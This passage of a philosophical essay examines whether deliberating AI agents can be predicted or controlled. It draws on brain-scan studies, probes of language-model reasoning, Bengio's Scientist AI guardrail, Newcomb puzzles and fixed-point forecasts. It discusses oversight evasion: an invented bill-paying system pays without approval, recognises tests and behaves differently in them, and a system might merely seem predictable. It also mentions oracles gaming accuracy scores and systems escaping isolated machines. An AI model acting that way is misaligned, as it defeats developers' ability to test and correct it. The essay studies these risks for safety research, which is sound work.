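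But a feature can take a lot of computation to predict even if it leaves out most of the answer. The middle digit of the product of two thousand-digit numbers depends on every digit of both, so predicting whether it is odd or even may take a large part of the work of multiplying them. Lloyd's deciders answer only yes or no, and their answers can still be as hard to predict as any. The last digit was easy to predict because nearly everything in the calculation is irrelevant to it. For an agent that deliberates, the equivalent would be a reason to think that its conclusions on most matters can't affect whether it stays inside the target set.

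### Brain scans of simple choices

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues tested how early a brain scan can reveal a choice. Volunteers lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They usually reported deciding in the last second before pressing.

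Soon and colleagues trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that went with each button. From activity in a region at the front of the brain, the program could extract information about which button the volunteer would press as early as 7 seconds before the reported decision. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind brain activity, so the researchers estimate that the true lead was up to 10 seconds. They could also predict *when* the volunteer would decide, mainly from other regions and about 5 seconds ahead.

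According to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the program predicted 55 to 60 per cent of the presses correctly, a modest improvement on the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Bode, He and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and looked for the same kind of patterns at the front of the brain (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, 2011).

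*Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) questions whether 50 per cent is the right standard of comparison. People who try to choose at random switch between two options about 60 per cent of the time, so their last choice is evidence about the next. In the paper's example, a volunteer freely chooses to add (A) or subtract (S) in the order S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each option occurs five times, but A is followed by S in three cases out of five, and S by A in three out of four. A program that always predicts a switch gets six of the nine later choices right. If it guesses the first choice at random, its average score over all ten is 65 per cent.

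They then trained a program to predict people's real choices in two similar tasks, using only the previous response. It was correct 61.6 per cent of the time in one task and 64.1 per cent in the other, which was at least as accurate as the predictions from brain scans. They suspect that the scans may have picked up leftover activity from the previous choice.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accept that the previous choice predicts the next about 62 to 64 per cent of the time, but deny that activity left over from the previous choice explains their result. They argue that this activity would have to be extremely easy to read. If the previous choice predicts the next 63 per cent of the time, their program would have to read the previous choice from it correctly about 88 per cent of the time to predict the next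 with 60 per cent accuracy. When they trained the program to detect the previous choice, it found no usable information. A later study of what people choose to imagine, *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, found predictive signals up to 11 seconds ahead that passed the same check.

The reply is convincing about leftover activity, but someone who knows only which button a volunteer pressed last can still predict the next press about as well as someone with a scanner.

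These experiments are weak evidence for or against shortcuts. If the brain starts preparing a choice 10 seconds before the person is aware of it, as Soon and colleagues believe, the scan may be picking up an early stage of the decision rather than bypassing it. Low accuracy may also be due to the scanner, which records blood flow in small regions rather than the activity of single cells. Above all, the volunteers had no reason to prefer either button, so they had nothing to deliberate about.

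### Choices that people make for reasons

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices that had consequences with choices that had none. Their 18 subjects first rated non-profit organisations, then saw them in pairs and pressed a button to choose one from each pair. In some rounds the chosen organisation would receive 1,000 dollars, and in others both would receive 500 dollars regardless of the choice. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and looked for the "readiness potential", a slow build-up before a movement. Since Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s, some scientists have taken this build-up as a sign that the brain decides before the person does.

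The readiness potential appeared before the pointless choices, but the researchers found no reliable sign of it before the ones that mattered. They think it may reflect random fluctuations in brain activity, which can tip a choice when there is no reason to prefer either option but have little influence when there is one. The statistical evidence that the potential was completely absent is only moderate, and the experiment doesn't show that a brain scan of the kind Soon and colleagues used would fail on choices with consequences. But the result makes it risky to generalise from button presses to deliberation.

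The subjects' earlier ratings predicted their choices far better. The table shows how often a subject chose the organisation they had rated higher. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

| | Ratings far apart | Ratings close together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choice decides who gets 1,000 dollars | 99% | 83% |
| Both organisations get 500 dollars anyway | 54% | 49% |

The choices people made for reasons were much more predictable than those they made for no reason. This counts against the idea that deliberation by itself makes an agent hard to predict. It fits Dennett's method of working out what an agent has most reason to do, which is also least reliable when the reasons are closely balanced.

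However, the subjects had already done some of the thinking when they gave the ratings, so a predictor that uses the ratings relies on that thinking. The decisions were quick, taking 2.3 seconds on average when the money depended on them and 1 second when it didn't. When the ratings were close, 17 per cent of the choices that determined the money went against them. Some of these subjects may have thought of something new, while others may have been nearly indifferent and chosen differently by chance. Ruth has four days, and her reasons are closely balanced, so a rating from Monday would probably be a less reliable guide to what she does on Friday.

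### Reading a language model's answer before it has finished reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can record the model's hidden state at each token, which is the set of numbers passed between its layers. They can then train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from those numbers. If a probe can predict the final answer early in the reasoning, the rest of the written reasoning may not have been necessary to reach it.

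*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's final answer, applied first at the first five tokens of the reasoning and then throughout it. The probes worked better on layers between the middle and the end of the network than on the last layer. In the paper's examples, where guessing is right half the time, the probe's accuracy jumps at a particular point in the reasoning. An observer who used the probe before that point would know much less about the answer than one who waited.

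Predictability also depends on the kind of question. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used a probe immediately after the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They did better than chance on trivia, but mathematical reasoning was harder to predict. This would make sense if models recall trivia answers but have to work out mathematical ones. The paper also describes a finding that a model may rank the right answer highest internally and still consistently fail to give it. A probe that correctly identifies the top-ranked answer could therefore mispredict the model's output.

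A probe may predict a model's answer correctly without detecting a decision. Just before a model writes "Thursday", its hidden state must contain whatever is needed to produce that word, whether or not "Thursday" will be its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. Sixteen tokens is perhaps a dozen words, so this probe gave almost no advance warning.

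The researchers also trained probes at the point just before the model mentioned a possible answer mid-reasoning. In two families of models, the probes predicted the answer the model was about to mention far better than its final answer. The result was the reverse with a different model, task and type of probe, so this isn't true of language models in general. Still, a high score is poor evidence of a shortcut unless the researchers have checked that the probe isn't simply predicting the next few words.

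The late results fit irreducibility but don't prove it, because a better method might read the answer where a simple probe failed. An early success wouldn't disprove irreducibility either. The model may by then have done all the necessary computing internally, so the probe would only be detecting a conclusion the model had already reached. A predictor counts as a shortcut only if it uses fewer steps than the model needed to reach the conclusion, which may happen before the model finishes writing.

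*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took hidden states from runs where a model reasoned step by step and inserted them, one at a time, into runs where it answered directly. On average, 17 per cent of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models from 2024. So some states contain enough to produce the answer without the remaining steps, but most don't, at least in a form the direct run can use. This is some evidence that the later steps often contribute something, though an insertion can also fail because the state is incompatible with the direct run.

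The same kind of comparison can measure how much deliberation changes the probabilities of a model's actions. Suppose the bill-paying system pays without approval in 2 of 100 cases when it has to act at once, and in 40 of the same 100 cases when it can reason first. An observer who relied on its immediate responses would be badly wrong, as the dealer was about Ruth's press. But researchers can't tell from this rise whether there is a shortcut. If the 40 cases are exactly those in which the files contain two invoices with the same number, a simple search of the files would predict them all. There may be no shortcut if nothing distinguishes the 40 cases until the system has nearly finished reasoning. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to try to predict the individual cases.

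*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for harmful behaviour. The researchers want to forecast a reasoning model's final output from its hidden states as it reads the request and reasons, because the written reasoning may be misleading. In one version, they let the model finish, label its response as harmful or harmless, and train a probe to predict the label from the earlier states. Whether a response is harmful is a coarse feature, and it may sometimes be as easy to predict as the last digit of a product. For example, if a model refuses every request for instructions to make a weapon, the request alone is enough to predict the refusal. The bill-paying system is harder to predict, because the request is the same as in its previous 10,000 payments and its action depends on what it concludes about the manager as it reasons.

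## Whether the agent can obtain and use its own predictor

Suppose the buyer's program does use a shortcut to Ruth's conclusion. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can derive a contradiction from this only if Ruth can run the program on herself before she decides. They think she can, because a predictor has to be simpler than the agent, and a sufficiently intelligent agent can use anything sufficiently simpler than itself. But "simpler" can mean shorter or taking fewer steps, and the argument needs a predictor that is simpler in both senses.

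### Short programs and fast programs

A very short program can take longer than the deliberation it predicts. A simulator, for example, reads a description of any agent and goes through the agent's reasoning step by step. It might be a few hundred lines long, however complicated the agent is. If Ruth were a program, she could easily run a simulator on her own description, but it would probably need several steps for each of hers. If it needed ten, it would take 40 days to reproduce her four days of thought. If she started it on Monday and gave the buyer her answer on Friday, she would get the prediction more than a month after that. Her running the simulator doesn't conflict with anything in the nature of deliberation.

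A fast program can also be too long for the agent to store, as the table of all Ruth's answers would be. If her answer depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, finding the right row takes only 40 steps, but the table has 2^40 rows, or about 1.1 trillion. Ruth has nowhere to keep it, but she could look up her answer if the buyer had the table and let her use it.

| | Fewer steps than the deliberation | More steps than the deliberation |
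| --- | --- | --- |
| **Short program** | The agent can run it and learns its conclusion early | The agent can run it but learns its conclusion too late |
| **Long program** | The agent would learn its conclusion early but may have no room for the program | The agent may have no room for it and would learn its conclusion too late |

The argument clearly works only for a program that is both short and fast. If Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean speed, as in the dinner example, they need a reason why a safety predictor has to be faster than the agent. A predictor that must approve each action while the system is working does have to keep up with the agent, but one that a developer uses once, before switching the system on, can take 40 days or a year.

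### What the agent needs besides the program

A predictor that works from the agent's code needs that code as input, and the agent can supply it because a program can contain its own text. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a deterministic world consisting of a short program that calls the agent's program and pays out according to the answer. The agent can read both programs, so it has no uncertainty about its situation, but it still has to work out its answer. If it tries to do this by running its own code from the beginning, each copy will start by running another copy, and none of them will ever answer. A useful predictor must avoid this loop.

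The agent's code isn't enough to predict what it will do if the agent changes as it learns. Ruth, for example, has a view about her lease on Wednesday that she didn't have on Monday. Likewise, predicting a language model that keeps notes requires the notes as well as the model. A language model usually can't read the file of numbers that defines it, though an agent with internet access could download the file if the developer has published it.

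To predict its own decision, the agent may also need to know its future inputs. Ruth's decision on Friday could depend on a telephone call on Thursday. If 20 things might or might not happen before Friday, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways the week could go. On Monday, the program can give at most a conditional forecast, such as "you will refuse unless the landlord writes". To learn what she will do, Ruth would also have to predict whether the landlord will write.

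Reaching a verdict that an agent will stay within the target set whatever happens doesn't require knowing the agent's future inputs. The verdict still holds if the agent reads it, because reading it is one of the things that might happen. A prediction of a single decision, however, may be correct only if the agent never sees it. To use a predictor of single decisions, the agent needs a fixed point, which is a prediction that stays correct after the agent reacts to it. The premise that an agent would learn its own conclusion from a predictor is therefore safest for verdicts about the target set, which leave most of the agent's conclusions open.

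If Ruth runs the program and it prints "refuse", she learns what the program predicts. To be certain of her decision, she must also be certain that the program is right, and for that she probably needs a proof that she can follow. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that an intelligent agent can run a simpler program, but this doesn't imply that the agent can know the program is correct. The agent also has to finish its calculation before it acts, as Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven showed.

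Intelligence alone doesn't ensure that an agent meets all these conditions, though an agent may well meet them. For example, a developer who proves that a system is safe might publish the code, the predictor and the proof together.

### Keeping the predictor from the agent

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss agents that can't run their own predictors and reject the idea as ad hoc. In a footnote, they compare it to the proposal to build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. They think an agent that can't run its own predictor would be even harder to build, because it would have to lack generality in one very specific way.

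This objection is weak because a developer can stop an agent from running a program without making it any worse at learning. A bank clerk who could easily learn to turn a key still can't open the vault if the manager has the key. Similarly, a developer can keep a system's code on a computer that the system can't reach. A very capable system might break into that computer. Preventing this is a difficult security problem, but engineers have some idea how to work on it.

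A better objection is that an agent may learn the predictor's result without running the predictor. Suppose a developer switches on only those systems that a perfect safety predictor has cleared, and a system knows this rule. The system can infer that it has been cleared because it is running. It is then as certain as the developer that it will stay within the target set, even though it has never seen the predictor or its own code. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the rule secret or sometimes switch on systems that the predictor hasn't cleared.

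So if it were impossible for an intelligent system to know that it will stay within the target set, hiding the predictor would not be enough. But it seems possible for a system to know this. A new employee who learns that her firm hires only people who will never steal has learned something surprising about herself, but she still has to decide how to do her job.

### Predictors that are complex but not intelligent

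Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that a predictor more complex than the agent might be intelligent too, and so start an endless regress of predictors.

But if "complex" means that a program takes many steps, a predictor can be both complex and stupid. Melo and colleagues' verifier, which tries a neural network on every possible input, takes vastly more computation than running the network once, but it only repeats one routine and has no plans of its own. Nobody could build a computer fast enough for the verifier to finish, which is a serious practical problem but not a regress.

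The regress is a danger if the predictor is a simulation. A simulator that runs a perfect copy of an agent contains a second agent, just as intelligent as the first. If the agent is clever enough to escape from its computer, so is the copy. A developer might run the copy on a machine with no connection to anything else and read only a single "yes" or "no" from it. He would have to be sure that the machine is isolated, but he could check this by examining the machine, without predicting what the copy will think.

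More generally, the regress ends once someone can establish by other means that a predictor is safe to use. It is endless only if every predictor in the series is as hard to assess as the original agent, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't show that this is the case.

### The good regulator theorem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to think that controlling an intelligent system requires something equally complex. They cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must be "structurally isomorphic" to it, so that their parts correspond one to one. A controller for an AGI would then be as complex as the AGI and perhaps as dangerous. They use this argument mainly against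 people who hope to control AI systems with predictors that give only probabilities.

Conant and Ashby proved something much more modest. They consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the response. The best regulators make the outcome vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and increases as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to the same state.

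To see why, suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. If the regulator always produced A in that state, the outcomes would be more concentrated, so their entropy would be lower. The best regulators therefore never produce different outcomes in the same state. They might still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but using only one would be simpler and just as good.

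The regulator's response is therefore a function of the system's state. The proof shows that the regulator is a "model" of the system only in this sense, and critics of the theorem object that the word implies much more. A regulator can satisfy the theorem without containing a representation of the system or predicting anything about it.

Suppose the bill-paying system can propose a million different payments, and a regulator allows only those on a list of the manager's approvals. If we only care whether an unapproved payment goes out, the outcome is always the same, so the entropy is zero and no regulator can do better. This regulator is a model of the system in the theorem's sense, but it has only two responses to a million possible proposals and contains no information about why the system proposes any of them. A regulator that blocked every payment would do equally well by this measure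 and also count as a model, although it has only one response.

So the theorem doesn't support the claim that a controller must be as complex as the agent, because a function, unlike an isomorphism, can give the same response to many states. The theorem is also a poor guide to safety, because the entropy of outcomes is also zero when a regulator always produces the same terrible outcome.

Another of Ashby's results, the law of requisite variety, comes closer to what Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need. It implies that a regulator must have enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. If an agent can cause harm in 1,000 ways, the controller needs 1,000 countermeasures if each harm requires its own, but only one if cutting the power prevents them all. How complex the controller has to be therefore depends on the ways the agent can cause harm, not on how complicated the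 agent's thinking is.

The appeal to the good regulator theorem also fits badly with the self-prediction argument, which assumes that a safety predictor has to be simpler than the agent. If every controller had to be as complex as the agent, no controller could rely on a simpler predictor, whether certain or probabilistic, and the intuition about deliberation would hardly be needed. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the theorem only as a good initial case and say it needs further discussion.

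### A strong predictor without goals

The feared regress also depends on the idea that a very intelligent predictor would be dangerous in the same way as the agent it predicts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that it need not be, because a system can predict what agents will do, including agents that lie and scheme, without being an agent itself. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that wants to build such a system, called "Scientist AI", presents the paper as its safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

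Bengio and colleagues think current AI systems acquire unintended goals first from training to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then from training that rewards outputs for having the desired effect on human raters. The proposed predictor avoids both kinds of training.

The developers label the training data to avoid imitation. They enter most text as a record that somebody said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The predictor treats the claim itself as a hypothesis that might explain why people say such things. The developers enter only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. Users can then ask how likely a claim is to be true, rather than how likely a person is to make it.

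To avoid rewarding the predictor for the effects of its predictions, the developers train it on a fixed set of data and never adjust it according to what happens after they release a prediction. For the same reason, they can't choose between two versions by checking which did better in use. They want its predictions to approach the probabilities that follow from the data and some neutral starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because its training doesn't favor any particular effect of its predictions.

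Separate code uses the predictor as a guardrail when deciding what to release. For each possible output, the predictor estimates the odds of a specified harm if the code releases the output and if it releases nothing. Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 with the output and 1 to 1,000 without it. Releasing the output would then raise the natural logarithm of the odds by about 2.3, so the code would withhold it if the threshold for the increase is 2.

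Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If we group all the predictors that could arise before training by their distance from the target, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

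They argue that *R* is tiny because they consider only harms that no single mistake would be likely to cause. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way to cause such a harm, and very few predictors do this by chance. They argue that *C* is small because training does not reward a predictor for its effects on the world.

The argument about *C* is the more doubtful one. Training regularly finds networks that would almost never arise by chance, such as those that write good English. Bengio and colleagues can answer that training rewards good English but doesn't similarly reward a dangerous predictor over a harmless one of equal accuracy. But perhaps some of the best ways to predict the world involve internal planning that brings goals with it, in which case training would favour dangerous predictors as a by-product. They reply that such a planner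 would either show up in the system's explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors. They admit, however, that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words. The formula is a theorem, but the claim that *C* is small remains a plausible assumption.

The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, several predictors that interact, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. This last gap matters because, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The interview also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, or who fear it will arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal neglects what would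 follow if it succeeded, and that it would run into the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents.

The same critic doubts that an AI system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The predictor in the 2026 paper does forecast the effects of its own predictions. If a forecast would influence the event it concerns, the predictor can work out what would happen after each forecast it might give. The separate code then chooses a forecast that would come true, or the closest one if none would.

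If the proposal works, it ends the regress, because the predictor can be more capable than the agent without needing a similar predictor of its own. It also shows how an agent could consult a predictor that it couldn't run by itself. In an agent with this guardrail, one part proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that chance is low enough. The agent as a whole therefore constantly uses a predictor of its own effects. This isn't paradoxical, because the predictor evaluates an action the agent has already proposed and gives only a probability.

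### Reasoning about a weaker predictor

An agent that can work out what its predictor will predict may be better off not doing so. The usual example is based on Newcomb's problem, which Huttegger models. You can take both a transparent box and an opaque one, or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds a million only if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Robert Nozick, who made the problem known in 1969, found that people divide almost evenly. Some take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields 1,000 dollars more. Others take only the opaque box, because people who do so leave with a million.

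*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that even philosophers who would take both boxes think you should bind yourself to take only one if you can do so before the predictor examines you, because that would cause him to fill the box. An AI system able to change its own code would bind itself this way if it thought in advance that it might face such a choice.

How the predictor works also matters. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson assumes that the predictor runs a simulation of you. He finds it no more mysterious that your free will could influence the simulation than that it could influence your own brain. One of his readers doubted that predicting someone's choice requires a complete simulation.

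Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has much less computing power than the agent and can't simulate it, but he knows in general terms how it makes decisions. The agent can simulate him completely. Suppose the agent looks for the best action given everything it has worked out.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
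2. If the box is full, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 dollars and taking one is worth 1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both is worth 1,000 dollars and taking one is worth nothing. So the agent takes both boxes in either case.
3. The predictor knows that the agent will reason like this, so he can predict that it will take both without simulating it.
4. He therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars.

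A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor and simply took one box would have received a million if the predictor knew this about it.

This example counts against the idea that a weak predictor can't foresee what a stronger agent will do. The predictor needs only a few lines of reasoning to be right, and the agent's extra power doesn't make it harder to predict. The agent also learns the prediction before it acts and then fulfils it, which closely resembles the self-prediction that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rule out. Whether it is such a self-prediction depends on whether the agent knows that the predictor is right.

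*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses the standard axioms of arithmetic, and the other uses the stronger standard axioms of set theory, which imply that whatever the arithmetic axioms prove is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest payoff, then the next highest, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

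If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box if and only if it does. It can't prove that any action will get it $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box will get it $1,000,000. So it takes one box, the predictor proves that it will, and the box is full. This works even though the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length.

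If the predictor has the stronger axioms instead, the agent can search for as long as it likes and work out exactly what the predictor does, but it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. So it treats the contents of the box as fixed, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. The agent does better when it can trust the predictor than when it can only calculate what the predictor will do. A commenter suggests that taking both boxes may be the right choice for an agent that can't prove the predictor's reasoning is sound.

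An agent can also help a weak predictor by deciding early. Suppose the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning for 1,000 steps, and assumes the agent will take both boxes if it hasn't decided by then. An agent that settles on one box within 1,000 steps gets the million, but one that uses all its computing power before deciding gets at most $1,000.

Being predictable can also help a player in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a human plays against a program that can fully simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars; otherwise both receive nothing. The human expects the program to predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The program predicts this, and its best response is to write 1. The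 human therefore earns 8 dollars more than the program, even though the program is the better predictor.

One commenter compares the human's predictability to a binding commitment. The program predicts that she won't back down, so it gains nothing by asking for more. Another points out that the result would be the same if she showed her number and left the room. The program's predictions don't have to be perfect. In a smaller version, the human can ask for 1 dollar, which she is sure to get, or for 2, which she gets only if the program predicts it. If the program is right with probability *p*, asking for 2 dollars yields 2*p* dollars on average, which is more than 1 when *p* is above one half. The program could avoid this outcome by changing its code to always write 9, but only if the human learned of the change before choosing her number.

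Ruth benefits in a more ordinary way from being predictable. Her supplier sells her paper on credit because he is sure she will pay at the end of the month. If she reconsidered every month whether to pay for paper she had already used, he would soon ask for cash.

Even an agent that could run its own predictor might have good reason not to, or at least not to let the result change its decision. If developers will use only AI systems whose behaviour they can predict, a system that wants to be used has a motive to be predictable. But if developers can't tell whether a system is predictable, it may only need to seem so.

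### Systems that recognise a test

Developers mostly predict what an AI system will do by testing it. A system can make these predictions wrong by detecting that it is in a test and behaving differently there, even without its own code or a simulation of its developers. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems have begun to do this, and mention that these systems may also be able to detect training.

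A developer needs to know how often a system recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. In an invented example, the bill-paying system goes through 1,000 tests. It recognises 600 of them and never pays without approval in those. In the other 400 it pays without approval 20 times, so the developer sees a rate of 2 per cent across all the tests. But if the system never mistakes real work for a test, and its real work is otherwise like the tests it didn't recognise, it will pay without approval 5 per cent of the time in real work.

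To correct the figure, the developer has to know which tests the system recognised. The system's written reasoning may reveal this, but the system may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests can also overstate the risk, since a system that thinks a situation is fictional may be more willing to do harm in it. If the system had recognised all 1,000 tests and passed them, the developer could not use that record to set an upper limit on how often it pays without approval when it believes the money is real.

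## Whether a probability is enough

If a predictor only has to give probabilities, the clash between prediction and deliberation disappears, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept. But an agent that learns the predicted probability may react in a way that makes it wrong. Anyone who relies on the probability also has to know how far off it could be.

### Announcements that stay correct

Suppose the buyer tells Ruth on Wednesday how likely he thinks she is to sell. She hates being taken for granted, so the more confident he sounds, the less likely she is to agree. If he announces the probability *P*, her actual chance of selling is

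0.9 − 0.6 × *P*

If he announces 90 per cent, her chance of selling is only 36 per cent, and if he announces 10 per cent, it is 84 per cent. He is right only if *P* = 0.9 − 0.6 × *P*, which means that 1.6 × *P* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.5625. This figure is a fixed point because Ruth reacts to it as she would to any other, and her chance of selling is then equal to the figure he announced.

A fixed point exists whenever the agent's chance of acting varies continuously with the announced probability. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so the true chance is at or above the announced one when the buyer announces 0, and at or below it when he announces 1. Since the true chance changes without jumps, the two must be equal for some announcement.

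Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year used a more general version of this argument to argue against the view that social scientists can't make correct predictions in public. Their version, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, also covers predictions of many numbers at once. In the standard example, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price, and so many farmers believe him and switch to other crops that the glut never happens. According to the theorem, if the farmers' reaction is continuous and the price stays within limits, he could have announced a different price that would have come true. Simon applied the same reasoning to opinion polls that influence an election.

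The theorem shows that a correct announcement exists, but not that a forecaster will find it by trial and error. Buck thought it described a forecaster who keeps correcting his prediction until it matches how the public responds, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. In Ruth's case, this kind of correction works. If the buyer could start at 90 per cent and keep replacing his figure with the true chance it would produce, he would get 36, 68.4, 49 and 60.6 per cent, and eventually approach 56.25 per cent. But if her chance of selling were 1 − *P*, he would alternate between 90 and 10 per cent forever, although 50 per cent would be correct.

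To announce the right figure first time, the buyer has to know exactly how Ruth will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this is demanding, because the reaction also depends on how far people believe the forecaster. Suppose Ruth only half believes the buyer, and her chance of selling is really 0.9 − 0.3 × *P*. If he announces 56.25 per cent, the true chance is about 73 per cent. The correct announcement would have been about 69 per cent.

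Palacio-Vera replaces the single reaction formula with a model of a large group in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who rush to withdraw their money because they expect a bank run. He finds that if the group contains enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the prediction.

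If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't. For example, when each depositor withdraws only if they expect most others to, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" are both fixed points. A forecaster who predicts privately has to find out what the depositors expect, but one who predicts publicly can make either prediction come true. This is a poor kind of foresight, because the forecaster is choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

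Even a forecaster who knows how Ruth will react may have a motive to announce something other than the fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions and tries to get the best possible score for accuracy, while its predictions influence the world. Suppose the oracle announces a probability *P* that Ruth will sell, and receives a penalty of (1 − *P*)² if she sells and *P*² if she doesn't. If *P* had no effect on her, the oracle would do best by giving the true probability. With Ruth's original reaction, the correct announcement of 56.25 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.2461. If the oracle instead announces 54.5 per cent, the true chance is 57.3 per cent and the average penalty is only 0.2455. The difference is tiny here, but it means that rewarding a predictor for accuracy doesn't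 ensure that it reports a fixed point. The remedy in the title is to leave the prediction's influence out of the calculation that adjusts the oracle. The oracle then moves its announcement towards what it observes, and stops only when the two match.

Grunberg (1986) still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating predictions about society have at least one correct alternative. But continuity isn't always enough when there is other uncertainty. Jordan (1980) studied markets in which traders learn from the forecast in *On the predictability of economic events*. He found that even a well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct forecast, except one that uses a very narrow class of data.

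### Agents with a threshold

Suppose Ruth has a firm rule, like Askell's rebel Bob. She sells if the buyer announces a probability below 50 per cent, and otherwise refuses. Announcing a probability instead of a certain prediction doesn't help him, because her chance of selling drops from 1 to 0 at 50 per cent, and any probability he announces is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

This is why it can be easier to publicly predict a crowd than one person. If 1,000 voters each have a different firm threshold, the vote moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points as the published forecast changes, so some forecast will be right to within 0.1 points. Ruth is one person, so her vote moves in a single step of 100 points.

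The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions. A climate scientist can say how much warming to expect if governments do nothing and how much if they cut emissions, and governments can act on either forecast without making it false. The buyer could similarly tell Ruth, "You will refuse if I put the chance at 50 per cent or more, and otherwise you will sell." This is correct as long as Ruth sticks to her rule. But it doesn't tell him whether he will own the shop, and she could decide to break the rule after hearing him describe it.

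Another way out is for the agent to act at random when the announcement is exactly at the threshold. If Ruth tossed a coin whenever the buyer announced 50 per cent, then 50 per cent would be correct. But nothing obliges her to toss a coin. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano put the randomness into the predictor instead. They defined a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A program can ask whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than a number *p*. If the program in question always finishes, the rules are:

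- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

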